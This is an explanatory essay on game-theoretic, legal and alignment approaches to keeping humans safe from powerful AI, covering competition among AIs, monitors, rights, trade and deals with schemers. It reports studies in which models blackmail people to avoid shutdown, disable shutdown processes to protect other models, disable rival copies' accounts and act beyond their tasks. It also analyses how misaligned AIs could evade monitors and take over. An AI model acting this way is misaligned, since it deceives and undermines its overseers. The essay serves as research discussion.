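Thompson thinks competition could protect people even if none of the AIs cared about them. In his model, each AI controls an area where it can take whatever it likes from humans, but it is not strong enough to rob its rivals. The game then goes as follows:

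1. The local AI either takes everything people have produced or skims off part of it.
2. If it skims, people stay, because they would lose more by moving.
3. If it takes everything, they move as much of their production as they can to a rival's area and never come back.
4. The local AI foresees this, so it weighs one large haul against a smaller income that continues.

It will skim if its patience, β, is at least (S − T)/(S − s), where S is the large haul, T is the income from skimming, and s is the income left after people have moved their production elsewhere. The same condition determines whether a lone AI will tax people instead of robbing them.

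How well this protects people depends on how much of their production they can move. Suppose they produce 100 units a year and will put up with losing 40. If they can move 90 percent of their production, a robbed area will yield only 10 units a year afterwards, and β must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

| Share of production that people can move | Patience needed for skimming to pay (β) |
|---|---|
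| 100 percent | 0.60 |
| 90 percent | 0.67 |
| 80 percent | 0.75 |
| 70 percent | 0.86 |
| 60 percent or less | Skimming never pays |

A programmer can move in a day, but a farm or a mine can't. An AI that could rob people over the internet might still reach them wherever they went.

Leaving also helps people only if a rival AI would treat them better. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it has less use for what people produce, is kinder, or is better at stealing. But the AIs could agree to take the same amount everywhere, or to send back anyone who left. Russian landowners had a similar problem with peasants who ran away to better masters, until a law of 1649 let them reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had left. Thompson accepts that his model fails if the AIs collude or one of them dominates.

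The AIs must also want what humans produce. Mohseni considers two or more AIs bidding to work with humans, who can choose only one. The winner gives humans a share x of the resources and keeps 1 − x of its full output, while a loser, working alone, produces only a fraction θ of that output. Each AI will therefore keep raising its bid until x reaches 1 − θ, which is also the most that an AI with no rivals would be willing to give humans. If θ is 0.95, humans get 5 percent, and adding more bidders doesn't raise their share.

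Competition among AIs could help people a great deal while AIs still needed human work. A single AI with all the bargaining power might pay people only enough to keep them working, while competing AIs would have to pay people what their work was worth. But competition can't create demand for human work once AIs no longer need it. Mohseni also warns that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, might bid as a single party.

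### How misaligned AIs could spread

Even if most AIs started out aligned, competition might favour those that weren't. Mohseni imagines a population in which each AI grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned AIs leave a fraction a of their resources to humans. Misaligned AIs leave humans nothing, but monitors catch each one with probability m, and a caught AI loses a fraction f of its resources. Misaligned AIs therefore lose a fraction fm on average, and they spread if fm is less than a.

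If a is 0.2, f is 0.8 and m is 0.5, a misaligned AI loses 40 percent of its resources on average while an aligned one gives up 20 percent, so the misaligned AIs die out. Developers could punish a misaligned model by retiring it, or customers could stop using it, so the punishment need not come from a court or the police.

The chance of catching a misaligned AI is lower if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because in the model only the aligned ones do any monitoring. If a share z of the population is misaligned, the chance falls from m to m(1 − z).

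| Misaligned share of the population (z) | Chance of catching a misaligned AI | What it keeps on average | What an aligned AI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 37.5 percent | 70 percent | 80 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 75 percent | 12.5 percent | 90 percent | 80 percent |

The tipping point is at z = 1 − a/(fm), which is one half in this example. Misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than half of all AIs and take over if they make up more. The tipping point falls if misaligned AIs get better at hiding, which lowers m. If m falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the tipping point drops to one sixth, and if m falls to 0.25, even a few misaligned AIs can spread.

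AIs that all cared about humans to some extent could have a similar problem. Each would prefer that the others support humans, and the AIs that cared most would give the most and so grow more slowly. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with its own resources cares too little and goes unpunished, the human share eventually falls to the restoring share or below. The ten aligned AIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example might therefore support humans for a while as their own share of the world's resources shrank.

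In a simulation of AI slowly becoming independent of humans, average human welfare fell below the pre-AI baseline three-quarters of the way through when the mix of AIs stayed fixed, but less than a third of the way through when the AIs that kept more resources spread quickly.

The assumption that AIs grow by keeping resources doesn't fit the present well, because AIs own nothing and companies make more copies of the models that customers want. It would fit much better if AIs could own what they earned and use it to run more copies of themselves. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Humans would qualify but might be too slow, so the best monitors might be simpler AIs that humans understood well and trained separately.

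### Whether AIs would police one another

AI defenders could work as fast as the AIs they guarded against, and could find and repair software flaws before an attacker used them. Having many defenders could also help, as long as they didn't all miss the same things. If ten monitors each had an independent 30 percent chance of noticing an attack, at least one would notice it about 97 percent of the time. If all ten missed the same attacks, the chance would still be about 30 percent.

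A monitor also has to act on what it notices. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all the models it evaluated sometimes acted against their users' goals to protect another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers think the models may be copying human loyalty, avoiding harm to other agents, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". Any of these would make them worse monitors.

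The same problem may also have appeared outside the laboratory. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared hacking methods on a message board, and reports no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it. If none did, they may have been sticking to their assigned tasks rather than acting out of solidarity.

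In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that agents often do that. They compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models.

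With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the others. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on its own was therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies would behave.

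In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Combining written safety rules with a safety lead who could change anyone's code worked best.

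These agents were all cooperating, so the experiment can't show whether rival AIs would restrain one another. But it suggests that m could be low even among well-meaning AIs, unless particular AIs have the responsibility and authority to watch the rest.

### When AIs get in each other's way

Rival AIs would have different aims. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes a little closer to that situation, with agents that served different users and had to share something scarce, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs.

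| Model | Value achieved by separate agents that could talk | Value achieved by one agent serving everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 percent of the best possible | 64 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 percent | 32 percent |

Larger teams did worse partly because many of their agents never did anything. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Dividing work among agents could also harm the people who depended on them. In a simulated clinic where facts about urgent patients arrived in pieces, GPT-5.6 Sol arranged care successfully in 93 percent of cases when one agent handled everyone, but in only 57 percent when each patient had a separate agent.

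AIs that coordinated this badly would struggle to plot against humans, but also to stop a dangerous AI. Adding a leader to direct the others improved the results in the shared-budget scenarios for teams of every size, but AIs that all obeyed one leader would no longer be a balance of power. The experiment is weak evidence of how hard AIs would fight, since the agents wanted only to serve their users and had nothing of their own to lose.

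Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct conflict. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Over four hours, some copies came to see the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and disabled the others' accounts. Being copies did not stop them from fighting when their instructions conflicted. They might have behaved differently if they had known from the start who the others were and why they were there.

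The harm would have fallen on that program's users. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies conflict and peace, gives the example of AI agents in a laboratory that fail to coordinate their safety procedures and accidentally release a dangerous pathogen. A war between AIs could do far more damage, because they would often be fighting over data centres and power stations that people also needed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely to last, humans might be safer with a single AI.

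AIs might avoid these wars because both sides would lose by fighting, which is also why humans and an AI might avoid war. That would spare humans the damage, but it would also make it easier for the AIs to agree on how to divide what humans had.

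## Law, trade and rights in place of force

Most people live safely among others who could easily overpower them, because the same law protects everyone. An AI stronger than humans might also obey a law it shared with them, as long as it gained more by obeying it than by breaking it.

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that trying to control AI could be a mistake. Writers on AI risk have mostly worried that an AI will carry out its task in a way nobody foresaw, and have neglected the possibility that it will try to eliminate humans because it sees them as a threat to its existence. If each side can destroy the other, attempts at control may start the war that people feared. Living with a superintelligence would then be at least as much a political problem, like keeping the peace between rival states, as an engineering problem.

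The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country of their choice. They would want neighbours who had a use for their skills, sold good things cheaply and didn't rob them. They wouldn't look for a country whose people were stupid and sickly, or study surveys of what its people valued. Hanson compares humans to workers making this choice while AIs are about as capable as people, and to retirees, with few skills to sell but property to live on, once AIs are far more capable. If AIs use the same law among themselves as they use with humans, he thinks people could live comfortably whatever the AIs want.

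In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that our ancestors feared strangers because their ways of keeping the peace worked only among people they knew. Trade, contracts and treaties now let very different people live together. But a comfortable retirement requires savings, and the poorer half of the world's population owns almost nothing. It also requires a country that keeps protecting retirees after they stop being useful.

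### Why punishment and a bare right to exist would fail

AIs are currently property, and Salib and Goldstein think this puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking the other. They look for a change in the law that would get both sides out of it.

Making it a crime for an AI to attack people would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it would have nothing more to lose unless it also had rights.

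The simplest right would forbid people from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent. Its owner could still make it work all day on the owner's projects. Salib and Goldstein model this arrangement with the payoffs below.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI obeys | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

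Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. An AI that expects exploitation gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. This peace is better for both sides than war, but it depends on the exploitation, because the AI would gain by attacking if humans left it alone.

It is also fragile. Without the right, humans who attack a peaceful AI get 5,000 and the AI gets nothing. The right in effect moves 1,500 of that to the AI. The AI must receive more than 1,000, or it will fight. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, and then it will attack. So the two shares must add up to more than 4,000. If a lone attacker could get only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would keep the peace, although both sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can estimate the real payoffs accurately enough to rule that out.

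An AI would also have good reason to doubt that the right would last. Everything the right gives the AI comes at humans' expense, so companies would always gain by weakening it. If humans expected the AI to become much stronger, they would also have reason to repeal the right while they still could. An AI that foresaw this would behave as if it did not have the right.

### How contracts could make peace pay

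Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights that make both sides richer: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who harm them. Corporations already have these rights.

The argument starts with an ordinary sale. If buyer and seller both keep their word, each gains 3. If one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1. Without courts, both would cheat, so the sale would not happen. With courts, the victim of cheating can sue, and after damages and legal costs each side ends up with 2. Keeping one's word is then the better choice whatever the other side does.

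A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other could be unenforceable, because if either side broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case. But they could make many small contracts that courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use for its own goals. Today the AI's owner could forbid the deal, take the computing time or delete the AI for asking.

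A single sale is worth far less than a successful attack, but sales can go on indefinitely while an attack ends them. At 3 per sale, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 sales. The choice between trade and war then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI keeps trading | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

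Attacking is no longer the best response to every choice the other side could make. An AI that expects humans to keep trading does best by trading too.

The rights to own property and to sue both matter, because an AI gains nothing from a sale if someone can seize the proceeds, and people who could damage it without being sued could use that threat to get good terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to lend to Portuguese ones because they could not recover the money if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower.

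Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The people in these examples also had lives and families to lose, which an AI would not have.

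### How much trade would be enough

The new game is a stag hunt, so each side will still attack if it is too worried that the other will. How much trust each side needs to hold off from attacking depends on how much trade is worth. The table shows the trust needed, calculated from Salib and Goldstein's payoffs.

| Value of trade to each side | Number of sales | How sure each must be that the other will keep trading |
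|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 99.9 percent |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50 percent |
| 10,000 | About 3,330 | 17 percent |
| 20,000 | About 6,670 | 6 percent |

Trade would give little protection if it were worth barely more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be worth far more, because humans and AIs could make billions of contracts.

They also assume that the AI values a sale in the distant future as much as one today. They say that without this assumption, more sales would generally be needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If the AI values each sale at β times the one before, an endless series of sales is worth 3/(1 − β). That is only 300 when β is 0.99, and it exceeds 5,000 only when β is above 0.9994.

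More frequent or more valuable sales would solve this problem, so it is easier to consider the total gain per year. An AI with a yearly β of 0.99 would keep trading if it gained more than 50 a year, which is 1 percent of what it could get by attacking. With a yearly β of 0.9, it would need to gain more than 500. Patience helps to keep the peace here, but in Saklakov's model it made an AI more willing to fight, because peace carried a constant risk of shutdown.

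A more serious problem is that the model gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it strikes, as if it then lost everything it had earned from trade. A real attacker could probably keep those earnings, in which case past trade would give it no reason to hold back and only future trade would matter. An AI that had traded peacefully with people for thirty years might attack in the thirty-first if it expected their work to be worthless from then on.

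Salib and Goldstein accept that rights will not protect people who have nothing left to offer. They think comparative advantage could keep people useful to AIs for a long time, as long as AIs are short of computer chips rather than energy.

### Whether the strong would keep the law

Realists doubt that law restrains powerful states, because no world government enforces it. Salib and Goldstein reply that companies, judges and police officers do live under a government that enforces the law. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract on game-theoretic grounds alone, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete model a bank account unless the law requires it. Even if a new law could not change what each side stood to gain, it would show AIs that humans meant to trade, so the AIs would have less reason to attack out of fear.

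This is a good account of why law would affect what humans do, but it is less informative about an AI that could ignore the courts. Hanson tries to fill this gap in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He imagines short people plotting to kill all the tall people tonight. They might succeed, but people rarely try anything like it. The plotters would have to organise the attack in secret, though many have tall friends, and each would have to wonder whether blond people would be next. Hanson thinks we let retirees keep their savings partly for reasons like these, and that AIs would let humans keep theirs if both had always lived under the same law. He therefore recommends letting AIs work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else, and warns against treating them as property.

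According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, a powerful AI would seem to gain by taking someone's property if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, is more than anything the owner might produce with it is worth. If a farm is worth 50 to the AI, theft costs 15 and the farmer's produce is worth 10, the AI would gain 35 by stealing the farm and so should steal it. Hanson's argument adds a further cost, which is that the theft could make the AI's own property less safe. If that cost the AI another 30, it would gain only 5 by stealing and would do better to buy the produce.

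But AIs would have less reason to fear that their own property would be taken next if everyone could see where the stealing would end, and the line between humans and software is an obvious place to stop. By the 1830s the Cherokee farmed, traded with their neighbours and had a written constitution. They also used American courts, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. American soldiers still drove them out in 1838, and thousands died, but white Americans did not conclude that their own farms were in danger.

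### What AIs might do with their freedom

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, suggests in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AIs might have a different reason to protect the weak. Even the most capable AI can expect newer ones to overtake it, so it may want a rule against harming less capable agents, much as young people want a rule that will protect them in old age. Such a rule could protect humans too, although AIs could also write one that protected only older AIs.

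Barnett's main argument concerns AIs that are still too weak to take over. An AI whose owner can delete it has good reason to hide any goal the owner would dislike, and to try to escape. The owner then has to watch it more closely, which gives it reason to get better at hiding. Legal freedom would let it pursue its goal openly. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could earn money and buy them, and turning to crime would put its whole business at risk. Barnett thinks people would lose little by granting these freedoms if alignment turned out to be easy, because an aligned AI could give its earnings to the people it cared about. He would still keep some controls.

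A critic who replied to the essay compares this to stopping burglary by giving burglars the money. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that would gain by doing it will look for a way to do it unnoticed. An AI will have more paperclips if it can own property, but it may have even more if it can also secretly start a pandemic. Suppose a pandemic would double the AI's wealth, and investigators would have a 40 percent chance of catching the AI. Even if they then took everything it had, it would end up on average with 1.2 times its present wealth.

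A court cannot punish an AI by taking its property if the AI owns nothing. Giving the AI property rights would let the court deter it, but in this example only if investigators would catch it more than half the time.

Someone also has to investigate violations. The critic argues that human law works because nearly everyone wants the respect of people they admire. Perhaps one person in a hundred doesn't care, but the other ninety-nine will punish a cheat even when they lose something by doing so. If nearly all AIs were like the one who doesn't care, a society of AIs could not trust its police, its judges or anyone else with access to weapons. Another reader suggests that corporations and states often behave ruthlessly too, and that institutions have restrained many of them. The critic replies that corporations also influence the rules they have to follow, and that the people who run them need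 clean air like everyone else.

The comparison with corporations is most reassuring while humans run the courts and can still defeat an AI that defies them. Later, AIs would have to enforce the law against other AIs, and people would be safe only if those AIs had their own reason to protect human property.

### Whether property would put AIs in charge

An AI might not need to break the law to become dominant. If AIs owned 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20 percent a year while humans' grew by 3 percent, they would own half of the world's wealth after about thirty years. They could spend it on computing power, political influence or weapons.

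Salib and Goldstein argue that rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. Rights make little difference to an AI that humans can reliably control, or to one that could already overpower humanity. They matter for AIs in between, but in their model those AIs will fight if they have no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay the war.

However, delay could be very dangerous if an AI used the time to raise its chance of winning from 30 to 95 percent. The model may also be wrong that war would otherwise come soon, since an AI that is still growing stronger is often better off waiting. In that case, if people didn't grant it rights, they might have several more years in which they could still switch it off.

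Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AI rights to stop AIs from using their wealth to become unbeatable. An AI could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might have to record how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights. Fines would depend on how much a violation had helped the AI gain power, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. They also advise against giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely or a broad right to privacy, which would make it harder for humans to judge their strength.

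These duties would be hard to enforce against an AI that could hide its actions from regulators. But companies that own AIs face few such duties today, and a regulator could start by imposing them on those companies.

Salib and Goldstein say that humans should give AIs these rights before the AIs become moderately powerful. Nobody will know exactly when that is about to happen, so they would rather humans act too early than too late. Humans who gave rights to an AI they could simply command would be giving up something valuable, which would help convince later AIs that the offer was sincere.

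But an AI should first be able to look after its own interests. The law lets children cancel most of their contracts because they might agree to something foolish. Salib and Goldstein cite a February 2026 report of a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order.

Rights given to AIs early might be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite against AIs after a failed attack, whatever rights the AIs had. They may be right, but an AI that grew rich quietly would give people no attack to unite against, and many people might work for it by the time they became worried.

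### Votes and territory

Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should vote. Foreign companies can enforce contracts in countries where they have no political rights, and governments seldom tax them so heavily that they leave. AIs might be equally secure without a vote.

In his own paper, Goldstein is more willing to give AIs a political role, and suggests making them citizens of existing democracies or helping them found a democratic state. Many scholars think democracies almost never fight one another, and an AI that felt loyal to its country might be less willing to join other AIs in a revolt.

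It is doubtful whether this pattern would extend to AIs. One common explanation is that voters dislike wars in which they might die, and an AI with backups might not share that fear. Elections would also be hard to run among voters who could copy themselves. If every copy had a vote, whoever controlled the most chips could win. If all copies of a model shared one vote, AIs would have almost no say, and citizenship would give them little reason to be loyal.

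Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. A border would give both sides an obvious place to stop fighting, and AIs with land and data centres to lose would have more reason to respect human cities. He would combine this with the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that hostile powers publish "price lists" for their military actions. Humans might announce which group of data centres they would destroy for each city they lost.

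The plan would work only if the AIs' most important computers were there, but an AI could put a few data centres in Antarctica and keep copies everywhere else. A separate country would also give AIs somewhere to build weapons in secret, unless they agreed to inspections. And it would conflict with Hanson's advice, since he thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart.

### Objections to treating AIs as persons

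Many people oppose giving AI systems any rights. Some object that legal personhood for AIs would obscure the responsibility of the humans who build and use them. Others, including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argue that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Some also worry that an AI that learned to value its own welfare would be harder to control.

Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. Corporations feel nothing, but the law lets them own buildings and sue tenants because that is useful to people. For safety, it matters whether an AI responds to incentives, which people can observe. Salib and Goldstein advise those who worry about AI suffering to rely less on that concern when arguing for rights. Scientists disagree about what consciousness is, and factory farming suggests that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing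 so requires sacrifice.

This answers the objection that AIs cannot suffer, but not the other two. A company might let an AI own a business so that the AI would be liable instead of the company when something went wrong. Lawmakers could keep the company liable as well, but the company would reasonably object to paying for the actions of an AI it could no longer control or delete.

The worry about control is harder to assess. People can let an AI own property without training it to value its own welfare. Still, AIs learn from what people write, and one that read thousands of court judgments upholding its rights might resist correction more firmly. But a misaligned AI already has a reason to resist correction, and rights might make it less desperate. There is no good evidence yet about which effect would be larger.

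### Deals with particular AIs

A company could also offer an AI something it wants without any change in the law. Two essays on the online forum LessWrong, *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) and *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), propose such offers. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share human goals while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. The company might promise a schemer money or computing time later if it admits its real goals now, while humans can still do something about them.

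Whether an AI would accept a deal depends on how much it wants. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of escaping and getting everything it wants, and will get nothing if it fails. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, then even if it trusts the company completely, it will refuse any offer of less than 5 percent of everything, which is more than any company could give. But if a few data centres would give it 90 percent of what it wants, it should accept if it thinks the company has more than about a 6 percent chance of keeping its promise. Deals are therefore most promising with AIs that have modest goals.

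Even a 6 percent chance might be hard to establish. Companies often test AIs in invented situations, so an AI could easily mistake a real offer for another test. If the company broke its promise, the AI could not sue. The company could make its offer more believable by giving the money to an independent trustee, or by keeping small promises to today's models and publishing the results, so that later models would learn about them in training.

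The company would have just as much trouble checking that the AI had kept its side of the deal. An AI could collect its payment for admitting to a harmless goal while hiding a dangerous one.

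## Aligning AI or not building it

Law, trade and private deals are ways for two sides with opposed aims to live together. Nobody would need them if the AI's aims didn't conflict with human ones, or if nobody built an AI strong enough to win. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

1. Technical plateau: scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI.
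2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
4. Oversight: extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

If AI progress hit a plateau of either kind, humans would not face a stronger opponent, and alignment would remove the conflict of aims. Oversight would leave that conflict in place, so people would have to keep winning it. Even a 0.1 percent chance of failure each year compounds to about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure over a thousand years.

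Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving even if AI governs the world, as long as people are still numerous and can make meaningful choices about their own lives. By this definition, humans could lose the power struggle and still survive.

AI progress could stall for technical reasons without anyone acting to stop it, but this is hard to rely on. Some researchers think intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising, or that developers will run out of human writing to train on. But AI is already helping to build better AI, and millions of AIs at about human level might be dangerous even without superintelligence. Progress would have to stop quite soon to keep humans safe.

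### Multiplying the chances of failure

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply together each route's chance of failing, given that the earlier routes have failed. If each of these chances is 50 percent, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. The table shows how the result changes for people with different views.

| View | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
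|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Even someone who is 80 percent sure of a plateau can put the risk as low as 5 percent only if they are also 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight would work.

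The multiplication is sound only if each estimate takes account of the failures before it, which is difficult to do. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a hard world, where each route fails 90 percent of the time, or an easy one, where each fails 10 percent of the time. Considered alone, each route has a 50 percent chance of failing. Multiplying those four estimates gives about a 6 percent chance that all four fail, but the actual chance is about 33 percent, because the first failure is a strong sign that the world is hard.

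Competition could undermine both approaches, because companies in a race would resist a ban, spend less time on alignment and give their AIs more freedom than overseers could manage. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that methods for making AI safe can also fail together. Ten methods are no better than one if they always fail in the same conditions, as when monitors all miss the same attacks. Dung and Mai compare seven methods and tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses are shared.

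One way of preventing AI from destroying humanity can also make another less likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is hurt, so there is no ban on further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity.

In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that one success would be enough. If banks, power grids and armies all came to depend on AI, they could grow more fragile together until a shock brought them all down, as happens to banks in a financial crisis. This could happen with AI no more capable than today's, so a technical plateau would not prevent it. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for predicting the future.

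### Training that carries over to new situations

An AI could leave humans alone without being morally perfect. It might care only about mathematics, or leave to explore space. But companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, so they will probably train AIs to pursue some people's interests against other people's. An AI with insatiable goals might also spare humans only if it were almost perfectly aligned.

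The best evidence on whether companies can give AI good goals comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's attempts to train its Claude models not to blackmail people. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

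| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22 percent |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15 percent |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its reasons | About 3 percent |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a person facing a dilemma | Close to zero |

The conversations, in which a person had to make the decision and the AI only gave advice, were the least like the tests but worked best. Training on them took very little text, while training on examples like the tests took about 28 times as much to reach a similar result. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader check of its behaviour.

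In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, though few of the stories resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it first learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

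Training a model on cases like those in a safety test can make it look safer without solving the underlying problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those cases.

Even the better methods have limits. Anthropic says it has used them on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. If that includes Mythos 5, the methods did not stop it from attacking real organisations during hacking exercises. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the blackmail results. Teaching an AI the reasons for good behaviour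 helps in more situations than giving it examples, but nobody can yet predict where it will fail.

Good behaviour in training doesn't show which values an AI has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values.

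AI might speed up this research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each fault already had a public test that showed whether a correction had worked. No such test exists for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

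Checking what an AI is thinking may also get harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so his team is putting more work into methods for examining what happens inside a model.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned. He would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's considered values over an average person's, but he is still very worried about future models. It is reasonable to hold both views, because people can correct today's models after they misbehave, while a superintelligence might have to be safe the first time it had a real chance to take over.

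### An AI that cares like a mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks humans should stop hoping to dominate a more intelligent AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. A mother is much more capable than her baby, yet the baby largely controls what she does, because she cannot bear its crying and wants it to thrive. Hinton expects a superintelligence with this instinct to keep it even if it could remove it, just as most mothers would not choose to stop caring about their children.

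The last point is the most useful part of the proposal. An AI that obeys only because humans can switch it off has a reason to escape. But if an AI cares about people, it would expect them to suffer if it stopped caring, which gives it a reason not to stop.

Hinton said he did not know how to build a maternal instinct into an AI. Evolution produced that instinct over millions of years, and mothers feel it mostly toward their own children, whereas an AI would have to care about billions of strangers. Training on stories about kind AIs reduced blackmail in Anthropic's tests, which suggests that training can affect an AI's character but is far from showing that it can produce a lasting attachment.

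Even if the idea worked, a motherly AI might keep people safe and happy but make all the important decisions for them, as parents do for a baby. Parents expect their children to take over one day, but humanity might never catch up with a superintelligence.

### An AI with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would rather build AI that doesn't pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose a system called Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world without acting on it. Its world model would produce theories to explain what people have observed, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability.

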